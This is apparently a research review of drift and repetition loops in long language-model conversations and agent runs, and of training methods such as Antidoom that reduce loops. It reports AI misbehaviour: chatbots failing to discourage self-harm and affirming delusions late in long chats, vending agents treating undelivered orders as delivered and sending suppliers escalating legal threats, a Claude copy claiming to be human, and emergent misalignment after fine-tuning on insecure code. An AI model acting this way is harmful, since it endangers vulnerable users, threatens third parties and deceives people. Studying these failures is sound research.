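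Reminders are another way to test whether distance from the instruction causes drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 200 simulated conversations per condition. Repeating the full description of the persona, or prompting the model to reflect on it, slowed the drift by 22 to 38 percent. Instructions about specific behavior, given when the drift passed a threshold, slowed it by 87 percent. If distance were the main cause, repeating the full description should have slowed the drift more than it did, so the content of the reminder evidently mattered a great deal.

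### Conversations with real people

Simulated users may not behave like real ones, and drift sometimes increases over the course of real conversations. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) covers 449 voice sessions with older adults and counts about 10 percent of the assistant's turns as drift. In sessions about physical wellness, the share rose from 3 percent of turns at the start to a peak of 38 percent about two thirds of the way through. In sessions about social wellness, it never exceeded 11 percent. Topic again made a large difference, and a session's content can change as it proceeds, so the rise may not be due to length itself.

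*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for an effect of length. It used transcripts from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm connected with their use of chatbots. The researchers had a model write the next reply in these conversations and varied how much of the earlier conversation it received. With 350 additional messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent.

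The earlier replies in these transcripts came mostly from GPT-4o, and many encouraged the user's beliefs, so a model might continue in the same manner. Moore and colleagues therefore adjusted for how often each behavior had already occurred in those replies. Another 100 messages still raised the rate of replies that supported delusions by about 4 percentage points and the rate of replies that suggested a personal relationship by about 6. Length, or something that comes with it, therefore had an effect beyond imitation of that one behavior. But the extra messages also contained more of the user's delusions and distress. Separating the effect of length from the effect of this content would require adding equally long but unrelated conversation, as Ding and colleagues did with filler.

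More context can also make a model more careful. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same 30 messages, in which a fictional user gradually developed psychotic beliefs. Four raters judged when each model began to treat the messages as signs of a possible mental health problem.

Claude Haiku 4.5 became more cautious at the third message, Claude Opus 4.5 at the fifth, Claude Opus 4.1 abruptly at the 21st and GPT-4o only at the 22nd. Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models never did. Each model had only one conversation, and the user's symptoms became more obvious over time, which gave every model more reason for caution. Even so, 11 of the 15 models became more careful as the conversation went on, whereas fading safety training would have made them less careful.

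In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested models at the first message, after 50 turns and after 116 turns of conversation with a user who believed reality was a computer simulation. According to 404 Media, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had the highest risk scores and the lowest safety scores. Differences between models therefore still matter in long conversations.

### Breakdown in a simulated vending business

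Agents can run for thousands of messages without a human user, so they allow much longer tests. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models from 2024 and early 2025 ran a simulated vending machine business. An agent started with $500, paid $2 a day, and had to order goods, set prices and restock the machine. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages, but the agent had access to only the latest 30,000 tokens and notes it could store and look up.

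Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task. But in its worst run it sold nothing. It treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, and its attempts to restock the machine failed. It then declared the business closed, but the daily fee continued, and it wrote to the FBI about financial crime. When the software prompted it to continue, it replied with mock legal notices and eventually announced that the business was "METAPHYSICALLY IMPOSSIBLE".

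Other models broke down after similar mistakes. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier increasingly extreme legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote out its tool commands as ordinary text in about 1,300 messages, so none of them worked. Gemini 2.0 Flash began writing a story about its own despair, but in that story it noticed the date on a delivery email, then went back to selling. As in the Gemini coding sessions of 2025, the change in tone came after repeated failure.

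Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's sales stopped with the day its 30,000-token memory filled up, after which the context no longer grew.

| Model | Memory full (mean day) | Sales stop (mean day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
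| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input can't be the only reason for the decline. But removing Gemini 2.0 Pro raises the correlation to 0.81 for the other eight models. Even the higher correlation would not show that a full memory causes failure, since a model that uses fewer tokens per simulated day takes more days to fill its memory and can also keep selling for more days.

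Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context had stopped growing, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling long before their memories were full. Context length may still have had some effect. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, it did worse with more memory, though they tested each size only five times.

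### What OpenAI has said since 2025

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), a post on its website, that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the post's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it gives an answer that violates the safeguards.

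OpenAI did not say whether the cause was the number of messages, their content or both. About a week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, it announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models.

By October 2025, OpenAI had built a test from long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable in longer conversations. It also reported that the safety of the new GPT-5 version held up better as conversations grew longer.

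OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) explains that a harmless-looking request can mean something different after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to connect such signals and reported that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. It did not publish the rates before and after, so it is unclear how many unsafe responses remain. ChatGPT also began to use short notes about serious risks from a user's earlier conversations.

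In such cases, the model may still be as cautious as before but fail to use an earlier message that should have made it refuse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives a related explanation for agents. The company's models had been worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. Dilution could contribute to both problems, because in both, the model has to use information from much earlier in the text. Dilution explains much less of the drift in therapy and philosophy conversations, where the models had no instruction to forget and the user's latest message best predicted the models' position.

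## Models talking to copies of themselves, and whether they return to base-model behavior

In the conversations that Lu and colleagues studied, the user's latest message largely determined how close a model stayed to its assistant persona. When two copies of a model talk to each other, software gives one copy a short opening, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want", and then passes each reply to the other copy as if a user had written it. After that opening, every user message comes from the model itself, and no person sets a task or changes the subject. Over many turns, these conversations tend to settle into a topic, a style or a loop, which researchers call an attractor state.

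### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

The best-known case comes from the report Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company ran 200 conversations of 30 turns between two copies of the model. In 90 to 100 percent of them, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or nearly empty messages. A researcher who set up such experiments recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all of the conversations took this course.

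Anthropic calls the result a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says it emerged without intentional training. The conversations shared a theme, but their wording varied. For example, a spiral emoji appeared an average of 15 times per conversation, or about 3,000 times in total, but 2,725 of those were in a single conversation that came close to looping on one symbol. More than 80 percent of the other conversations never used the emoji.

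When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the spiritual stage. The later turns therefore occur only because the software keeps requesting replies after the conversation has naturally ended, which is probably rare in training data. Claude Opus 4 can also reach the spiritual stage when it has a task. It did so within 50 turns in about 13 percent of automated safety tests that gave it a task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

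Later Claude models have settled on other subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of tests Anthropic reported in April 2026, lists the most common topic for several models, again from 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
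| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether their words are a performance | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

The 35 percent for Claude Opus 4 is much lower than the figure in the 2025 report, probably because the new count records only the main topic of each conversation. According to Section 7 of the same summary, 55 percent of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops about the conversation itself, not in strings of emoji.

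### Procedures, farewells and empty messages

In February 2026, a researcher posted results for many more models on a forum. Each pair of copies talked for 30 turns, starting from one of five open-ended prompts, and both copies had the standing instruction to be a helpful assistant. Each model's conversations ended in roughly the same state across the five prompts, but the end states differed greatly between models.

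Copies of GPT-5.2 wrote procedures, checklists and numbered versions of documents, which they kept refining. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast wrote more and more excitedly until they were producing strings of invented words. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 examined their own honesty, said goodbye and then exchanged empty messages, until one wrote that the silence had become a loop. Some smaller open models repeated whole paragraphs word for word.

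The researcher also tried to steer GPT-5.2 away from its usual end state. When the opening prompt asked for a conversation about rock climbing, the copies first gave each other advice. They then explained why different gyms grade the same climb differently, turned the explanation into a script for settling arguments, and finally sent the sentence "Grades are local" back and forth. In another test, the standing instruction prohibited frameworks, version numbers, code and decision trees, but the copies had built a branching decision procedure by turn 22. When the researcher combined the prohibition with the climbing topic, three conversations stayed on climbing, although the copies analyzed it in great technical detail.

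Giving one copy the role of a human user changed the subject of the conversation more than the style. One copy of Grok asked for help with a spreadsheet, and within several turns both were writing in capital letters about fantasy football and video games. The copies of Claude again said goodbye, for example by saying that the laptop was closing.

Readers of the results objected that all five opening prompts had a relaxed, free-spirited tone that might invite mystical talk. The tone may have contributed to the spiritual endings, but it can't explain the differences between models, since GPT-5.2 received the same prompts and wrote procedures instead.

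### Where debates end

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied these differences more systematically. They had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side in favor and the other against. Each debate was between two copies of one model or two different models. As a control, copies also discussed the topics without assigned sides.

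The researchers converted each reply into a vector representing its meaning and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the remaining differences came from the model, its role and its partner. Debates between copies began in the same region of the vector space, then separated as each model moved toward its own region. The same pattern appeared when no sides were assigned, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

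To measure the separation, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbor, and divided it by the spread of the first model's own replies. If $\mu_A$ is the center of model A's final replies and $W_A$ their average squared distance from it, this score is equal to

$$S=1+\frac{W_B}{W_A}+\frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{W_A}$$

The separating paths and the repeated runs are better evidence of separation than the score. Ko and Geiping treat scores above 1 as separation, but the score cannot fall below 1, and two models with identical sets of replies would score 2. Four of the eight reported scores are below 2, and the highest is 4.08, for Gemini Flash.

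Another model then rated the style of each reply from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the others, averaging 0.33, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Grok 4.1 argued the most and agreed the least, while Nvidia's Nemotron expressed itself forcefully but agreed with nearly everything. Models also picked up their partners' habits. Those paired with Claude Haiku commented more on the conversation, and those paired with GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 flattered more.

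Ko and Geiping mention one proposed explanation for Claude's spiritual conversations, that each copy replies with a slightly intensified version of what it has just read. If a tendency grew by 5 percent per turn, it would be more than four times as strong after 30 turns. Not every tendency grows this way. In the discussions without assigned sides, each model's opinions settled at a different level instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

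### The conjecture that chat training wears away

The researcher behind the February experiments proposed a working theory that attractor states take a model so far from the text it was trained on that its chat behavior erodes and it returns to base-model behavior. The researcher added that something more interesting might be going on.

A conversation between copies of a model is plausibly unfamiliar to it, since chat training rarely includes two assistants who congratulate each other for 30 turns or keep talking after both have said goodbye. But that doesn't mean the model will return to base-model behavior. It could instead apply a habit from post-training where that habit no longer makes sense.

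One incident looks like base-model behavior. After its partner wrote that their exchange was complete, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 produced a label that normally introduces a human's turn, then claimed to have been a human all along. A base model continuing a transcript would also write the next speaker's label. The researcher saw this only once. In a follow-up, the researcher asked the model whether it had been a human, and it said yes. But when told to answer directly whether it was a human or Claude, it said it was Claude, so its trained identity was still available.

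The differences between models are only weak evidence against the conjecture. A return to base-model behavior might make models more alike, but GPT-5.2, Grok and Claude also have different base models, which could explain their different end states. The content of the end states is more informative, because checklists, offers of further help and praise for the other speaker are typical of assistants. Ko and Geiping note that researchers generally trace flattery to training on human preferences. A stricter comparison would keep the base model fixed and vary only the post-training.

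### The Olmo checkpoints

This comparison is possible because the Allen Institute for AI has released checkpoints of its Olmo models from several points in post-training (supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning). In the February experiments, many of these checkpoints talked to copies of themselves.

Early in supervised fine-tuning, the reasoning version of Olmo repeated tokens and short phrases when talking to a copy of itself. At step 1,000, for example, it listed ways it could help, then kept adding postscripts, each with another offer. By step 6,000, the two copies exchanged identical paragraphs in every conversation. After preference optimization, the conversations became more varied, with programming tutorials and fantasy stories in which the plot moved forward. Early reinforcement learning produced the richest conversations, about physics, gene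 editing and deep-sea animals. By step 2,300 of that stage, four of five conversations had shrunk to calm phrases about listening and waiting, often decorated with plant emoji.

The researcher thought the early checkpoints looked much like a base model because they repeated so much, and saw this as support for the conjecture. A reader then measured the repetition in all the experiments by compressing the transcripts. Repeated text compresses well, so more repetitive transcripts have higher ratios. A ratio of 20 means that a file shrank to a twentieth of its size. The ratio was about 57 for Trinity Large Preview, the most repetitive model, and about 9 to 12 for most models from the leading companies. The table gives the ratio for each run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model.

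| Stage of training | Compression ratios |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, step 1,000 | 17, 24, 43, 54 |
| Step 3,000 | 28, 30 |
| Step 6,000 | 23, 35, 40 |
| Step 9,000 | 35, 36 |
| Step 10,790 | 21, 30 |
| After preference optimization | 16 |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 100 to 750 | 15, 15, 17 |
| Final model | 17 |

The numbers are rough because runs of the same checkpoint differed by a factor of up to three, and the ratio also depends on how much text a file contains. Measured repetition was still lower after the later stages, which fits the idea that more post-training makes a model less likely to loop.

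Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, fits less well with the idea that loops are a return to the base model. If they were, they should become rarer as fine-tuning moves the model further from the base model. The 32-billion-parameter model shows no such trend. In the 7-billion-parameter version, repetition increased overall as fine-tuning continued, with the ratio rising from 22 at step 1,000 to 57 at step 30,000, then falling to 46 at step 43,000.

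The wording of the loops also suggests that the models did not return to base-model behavior. The fine-tuned models repeated polite offers of assistance, which they had learned to write in post-training. A simple explanation is that two assistants without a request can do little except offer help. Their offers soon become identical, and each repetition in the context makes another more likely, as Xu and colleagues found for repeated sentences. The calm phrases are even harder to explain as a return to the base model, because they became dominant late in reinforcement learning, when the model had received the most post-training.

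The experiments also did not include the Olmo base model, so they can't show how closely the early checkpoints resembled it. The amount of post-training alone does not predict repetition across models, since Llama-3.3-70B, a finished assistant, had a ratio of 34.

### Lists that run past what a model knows

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) had already compared base and tuned models under controlled conditions in *From Loops to Oops*, using lists instead of conversations. They chose 95 questions that each have a short, complete set of correct answers, such as the colors of the Olympic rings, and prompted the models to give 25 answers to each. Once a model runs out of correct answers it knows, it must invent one, repeat one or stop.

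Smaller models and earlier pre-training checkpoints mostly repeated themselves, while larger models in the same family and later checkpoints invented more answers. On questions about people who do not exist, invented answers rose from about 15 percent in models with fewer than a billion parameters to more than 30 percent in larger ones. Instruction-tuned models also repeated themselves less and invented more answers than their base models. The tuned Llama 3 70B was an exception, because it often stopped early or changed the subject and so gave fewer answers of every kind.

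The same behaviors appeared in a regular order within a single output. One model, asked for 25 planets of the solar system, listed the eight planets, Pluto and four asteroids, including Ceres, then cycled through those four until it reached 25 and started the list again. In biographies of obscure people, models moved from true statements to invented ones, then to rephrasings of earlier sentences, and finally to exact repetition. Ivgi and colleagues measured the change by dividing the number of different tokens by the length of the text. This ratio was typically 0.7 to 0.8 for Wikipedia articles but fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens in weaker models.

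Late in an output, a model behaves as a less trained model does earlier in its output, which resembles the loss of training that the conjecture describes. But base models go through the same stages, so a tuned model that reaches the last stage has not necessarily returned to base-model behavior. The order of the stages is also partly unavoidable, because a model can repeat an answer only after giving it.

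At higher sampling temperatures, models repeated less but invented more and gave fewer correct answers. Telling the tuned models to list only facts they were sure of made nearly all of them invent more.

Ivgi and colleagues also looked for passages copied from training data, like those ChatGPT produced after repeating one word. They searched for matches of 8 and 16 tokens and checked candidates by hand, but found no copied text longer than a few tokens apart from stock phrases, such as the standard opening of a Java program. When a model kept writing after finishing a list, it usually repeated the list or wrote another in the same format. Running out of knowledge did not make these models recite training data, and Ivgi and colleagues suspect that recitation requires much stranger input.

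### Uniform answers that begin in the base model

Newer research complicates the comparison by tracing some apparently post-trained behavior to the base model. Different copies of an assistant often give nearly the same answer to an open question, and many researchers have blamed post-training for this. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) compared the stages of post-training and found that answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning increased the similarity only slightly.

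They then asked three base models for metaphors for time. The answers varied with a plain prompt but were much more uniform when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's answer might. With that opening, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87 percent of its answers, and Olmo 3 compared it to a thief in 85 percent.

Fortier and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can create such a preference, using the base version of Llama 3.1 and about a thousand examples that included a single metaphor for each tested topic. When the metaphor used the comparison the model already preferred, that comparison appeared in 48 to 92 percent of later answers. When it used the model's sixth most common comparison, the figure was only 1 to 12 percent. The model never adopted a comparison with food, such as time as a sandwich, from a single example. It adopted the sandwich comparison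 only when the training data contained about five to seven copies of the example.

Something similar may happen in conversations between copies. A favorite theme could come from pre-training, and post-training could bring it out and strengthen it. If so, its appearance would not mean that the effects of post-training had worn off. In these tests, base models gave uniform answers only when they wrote like an assistant. However, Fortier and colleagues measured the similarity of separate short answers, so their results do not show what happens over a 30-turn conversation.

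### Scoring the same text under both models

Neither the February experiments nor the debates compared the late part of a conversation with a base model's predictions. Researchers could give the saved transcript to both the tuned model and the base model and compute the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. If the tuned model returns to base-model behavior, this divergence should shrink more than it does in an ordinary conversation of the same length.

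*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) makes a related comparison of three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model: the base model, the assistant, and the assistant after further fine-tuning on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The assistant assigned a low probability to a harmful answer, while the base model and the further-tuned model assigned the same answer similar, much higher probabilities. Giordani concludes that the extra training eroded the assistant's alignment rather than teaching it something new. However, that training changed the model's parameters, whereas a long conversation changes only the context, so the result is a precedent for comparing models' probabilities in this way but not evidence about attractor states.

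The method can understate the difference between the models when a conversation loops. Both models copy the same text, so the average divergence could fall almost to zero even if they still differ wherever the text could plausibly continue in more than one way. Suppose the tuned model gives the next token of a loop a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.98. If all other tokens count as one alternative, the divergence is about 0.003. At a point where the tuned model would offer help with a probability of 0.7 and the base model with 0.1, the divergence is about 1.03, as much as about 330 loop tokens combined.

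A better test would be to add a new message to the end of the saved transcript, as Ding and colleagues did with coding sessions. The message could ask a factual question, make a harmful request or ask who is speaking. If the tuned model's answer matched the base model's and not its own answer in a fresh conversation, that would be good evidence that it had returned to base-model behavior. If it answered as an assistant, post-training would still be affecting its behavior, whatever the preceding turns looked like. If both models produced nonsense, the transcript would have disrupted processing that they share.

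Olmo is well suited to this test because its base model and many intermediate checkpoints are public. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base models behind GPT-5.2 and Claude, so only they can run the same comparison on the procedures and farewells those models produce.

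## Training a model not to enter loops

In the tests on Olmo checkpoints, repetition fell after the later stages of post-training, so training can change how often a model loops. Developers can also train against loops directly. This changes the model's parameters, so it needs no special settings when the model is in use, unlike sampling penalties, which are applied each time the model picks a token.

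### Three early methods and what they say about the cause

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the usual training objective, which only rewards a model for giving the correct next token a high probability. They added a penalty on the probability of tokens that already occur in the text:

$$-\ln P(x)\;-\;a\sum_{c}\ln\bigl(1-P(c)\bigr)$$

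Here $x$ is the correct next token, $c$ runs over the earlier tokens other than $x$, and $a$ sets the strength of the penalty. An earlier token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.1. The model then wrote its own continuations, and further training penalized every token in a repeated sequence.

With both steps, the share of duplicate four-word sequences under greedy decoding fell from 44.2 to 5.8 percent, compared with 0.6 percent in human text. Changing the objective can therefore prevent many loops, but this doesn't prove that the objective caused them.

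Xu and colleagues, who had measured self-reinforcement, tried to train it away with a method called DITTO. They filled the model's input with copies of one sentence and trained the model to make each copy less likely than the one before. If $P_n$ is a token's probability in copy $n$, the loss is

$$-\ln\bigl(1-\lvert P_n-\lambda P_{n-1}\rvert\bigr)$$

They mostly used $\lambda=0.5$, so a token with probability 0.8 in one copy should have probability 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after.

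DITTO reduced duplicate four-word sequences from 44.2 to 22.0 percent, while the full version of unlikelihood training reduced them to 7.6 percent. But unlikelihood training did not remove the self-reinforcement that sustains loops. When Xu and colleagues fed repeated sentences to the trained models, the sentence still became more probable with each copy after unlikelihood training, whereas its probability dropped rapidly after DITTO.

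Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, looked for the cause of repetition in the training data. They trained small GPT-2 models on texts with different amounts of repetition and found that models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. They then tested repetition dropout, which hides a random share of the repeated phrases from attention during training so that the model can't rely on copying them.

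On Wikipedia text, repetition dropout cut the share of duplicate word pairs in the output from 47 to 10 percent. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen words cut it only to 38 percent. All the models were trained with the standard objective, so that objective does not cause severe looping unless the model can also learn from repetition in the data. Repetition dropout also raised perplexity from 22.0 to 28.3, because much of the repetition it hid was useful.

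The same study also tested how fine-tuning affects repetition. In Llama-2-7B, 48 percent of word pairs in the output were duplicates before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, lowered the share to 15 percent. Fine-tuning instead on more repetitive instruction data made from Wikipedia raised it to 54 percent. The two datasets also differ in other ways, but the result shows that instruction training can make loops more common.

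### Antidoom: training on the token that starts the loop

Antidoom, a method for small reasoning models, changes the model's prediction only at the point where a loop begins. Liquid AI described it in July 2026 in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*. It adapts a technique that Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) developed in *Antislop* to stop models from overusing certain words and phrases. In their tests, Gemma-3-12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often in stories as people do in their writing.

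The model first answers thousands of prompts at low temperature, where loops are common. Software then searches the answers for a passage that repeats at least four times in a row and covers at least 60 characters. Liquid AI chose these limits to avoid missed loops and false alarms.

When the software finds a loop, it goes back to where the model first began to repeat the passage. The first token of that repeat becomes the rejected token, and training uses none of the text after it. At this point the context contains only one copy of the passage, so other continuations are still plausible. A few copies later, self-reinforcement has pushed the probability of the loop tokens close to 1, leaving few usable alternatives. If the model picks a different token at the start of the repeat, it may never produce the later loop tokens.

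The alternatives come from the model's own list of likely tokens at that position. Liquid AI removes very short tokens and those without letters or digits, then keeps up to 20 of the rest. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered models trained with the same method, also requires each alternative to be at least 1 percent as probable as the most likely one.

Loops in an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B most often began with the tokens "the" (11 percent), "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But". These words are often useful in reasoning, so suppressing them too strongly makes the model reason worse. Liquid AI therefore limits the share of the training data that any one of them can take up.

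### One training example

Suppose a model solving a counting problem writes "Wait, let me check the second case." five times in a row. The training text contains the prompt and the reasoning up to the end of the first copy. The rejected token is the second "Wait". For simplicity, the only alternatives are "The" and "If", and the probabilities ignore all other tokens. The scores in the table are invented.

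| Token | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (rejected) | 6.0 | 0.67 | 5.0 | 0.31 |
| The (alternative) | 5.0 | 0.24 | 5.5 | 0.51 |
| If (alternative) | 4.0 | 0.09 | 4.5 | 0.19 |

For each alternative $c$, let $\Delta_c$ be its raw score minus the score of the rejected token. With the settings in *Jais 3*, the part of the loss that favors the alternatives is

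$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}w_c\,\ln\bigl(1+e^{2-\Delta_c}\bigr),\qquad w_c=\min\!\Bigl(1,\max\!\Bigl(0,\tfrac{2-\Delta_c}{2}\Bigr)\Bigr)$$

where $C$ is the set of alternatives. Before training, "The" trails "Wait" by 1 and "If" trails it by 2, which gives a loss of 3.53. Afterward "The" leads by 0.5 and "If" trails by 0.5, and the loss is 1.93. Once an alternative leads by 2, its weight $w_c$ is zero and it has no further effect.

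The rest of the loss keeps the model close to its original state. If $z_v$ is the current score of token $v$ and $z_v^0$ its original score, this part is

$$\frac{0.4}{|N|}\sum_{v\in N}(z_v-z_v^0)^2+\frac{0.05}{|T|}\sum_{v\in T}\max\bigl(|z_v-z_v^0|-0.5,\,0\bigr)^2$$

The set $T$ contains the rejected token and its alternatives, and $N$ contains the rest of the vocabulary. Tokens in $T$ can move by up to 0.5 without penalty, and the penalty beyond that is small. Any change to tokens in $N$ is penalized much more heavily. In the example, only "Wait" moved by more than 0.5, which adds 0.004 to the loss.

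Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) usually compares two complete answers and adjusts the probabilities of all their tokens. Antidoom adjusts only the prediction of a single token in an unfinished text. It also raises the probabilities of several alternative tokens, so that one overused token does not replace another.

Antidoom also limits changes in raw scores instead of probabilities. If the rejected token's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the combined probability of all other tokens doubles, even if their scores stay the same. A limit on probability changes would counteract this shift by altering the scores of unrelated tokens, whereas a limit on raw score changes would not.

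### Fewer loops, unless training goes on too long

Liquid AI, which developed Antidoom, reports that the method reduced the share of looping answers from 10.2 to 1.4 percent in the early LFM2.5-2.6B model, and from 22.9 to 1 percent in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Collecting the examples for LFM2.5-2.6B took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took one to two hours on one GPU.

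Both models also scored higher on standard tests. Liquid AI credits this entirely to the reduction in loops, since the training examples teach nothing new about mathematics or code. Before Antidoom, LFM2.5-2.6B did better as the temperature rose and loops became rarer. Afterward, both models did best at low temperature.

Liquid AI usually stops training when the alternatives beat the rejected token in about 35 percent of comparisons, because longer training tended to make the model worse and often created new loops. Training to this point typically reduces loop rates from 20–30 percent to 1–2 percent. Such a low threshold can be enough because greedy decoding avoids the rejected token if even one of up to 20 alternatives beats it.

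Other tokens can also start new loops elsewhere after a successful first round. Liquid AI then repeats the whole procedure on those loops.

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested Antidoom independently on Qwen3.5-4B. With early stopping, loops in 400 answers fell from 181 to 0, as counted by Antidoom's own detector. When they instead trained on all the examples, 26 answers looped and accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell from 88 to 15 percent.

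Antidoom did not help Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. The software found only 2,080 training examples for it, compared with 20,000 for Qwen. Of 96 test answers, 18 looped before training and 18 looped after it. Four of the original loops disappeared, but four new ones appeared.

### How loop rates change during post-training

Liquid AI had used a broader method for an earlier model. For each prompt, the model wrote six answers, and another model chose the best one as the preferred answer. If any of the six looped, a looping answer became the rejected one, whatever its score. Early in reinforcement learning, the company also penalized repeated sequences. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (January 2026) reports the loop rate after each training stage.

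*Jais 3* does the same for six models trained with Antidoom's method, the largest with 375 billion parameters. A team from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and two companies, Cerebras and Inception42, developed them. The percentages in the table are comparable within a row, but not directly comparable between the two developers, who used different prompts.

| Model | Before supervised fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
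|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | 15.74 | 14.98 | 4.32 | 0.36 |
| Jais 3, 0.9B | 16.5 | 31.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Jais 3, 3.7B | 9.1 | 15.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Jais 3, 7B | 10.3 | 14.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Jais 3, 32B | 4.0 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Jais 3, 36B | 5.5 | 9.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Jais 3, 375B | 3.9 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning made loops more common in all six Jais models and hardly changed the rate in Liquid AI's. Like the Olmo results, this is evidence against the idea that loops are a return to base-model behavior. However, the first column does not show base models. The Jais models started from finished assistants, which the team trained further on Arabic and English text before supervised fine-tuning.

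Preference training made loops much rarer in every model. The largest Jais model has about a hundred times as many parameters as the models in Liquid AI's tests, and its loop rate still fell by almost two thirds. Antidoom's training also made the loop rate depend less on temperature. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Jais model looped in 18.8 percent of answers at a temperature of 0.1 and in 7.7 percent at 0.6. Afterward, the rate was below 2 percent at all three temperatures tested.

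Reinforcement learning reduced the rates further, probably in part because a looping answer rarely reaches a result and so is rarely rewarded. But these models had already had preference training against loops, so the figures don't show how much reinforcement learning would do alone.

The same kinds of training can also cause loops. *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of models for conversations with autistic children, found that ordinary DPO made models more prone to loops. These models gave a lower probability to the end-of-text token, even where a reference answer ended.

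In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026), three variants of a reinforcement learning method made a model collapse. All 30 answers that the researchers inspected ended in a loop that began with "The". The method adjusts the credit for individual tokens, and at the positions it selected, it rewarded "The" more often than it penalized it. This made the word more likely, and once a phrase containing it had started to repeat, self-reinforcement could keep the repetition going.

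### Editing neurons, and answers that still do not end

Lazaridis and colleagues mainly studied whether they could remove loops without training, by editing a few parts of the network. They used four Gemma 4 models, which often fail on long factual lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for each of the remaining 41.

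To find candidates for editing, they estimated how much removing each neuron would change the probability of the loop token. They then edited the most promising neurons and had the model write full answers. In E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 answers used to choose the edit.

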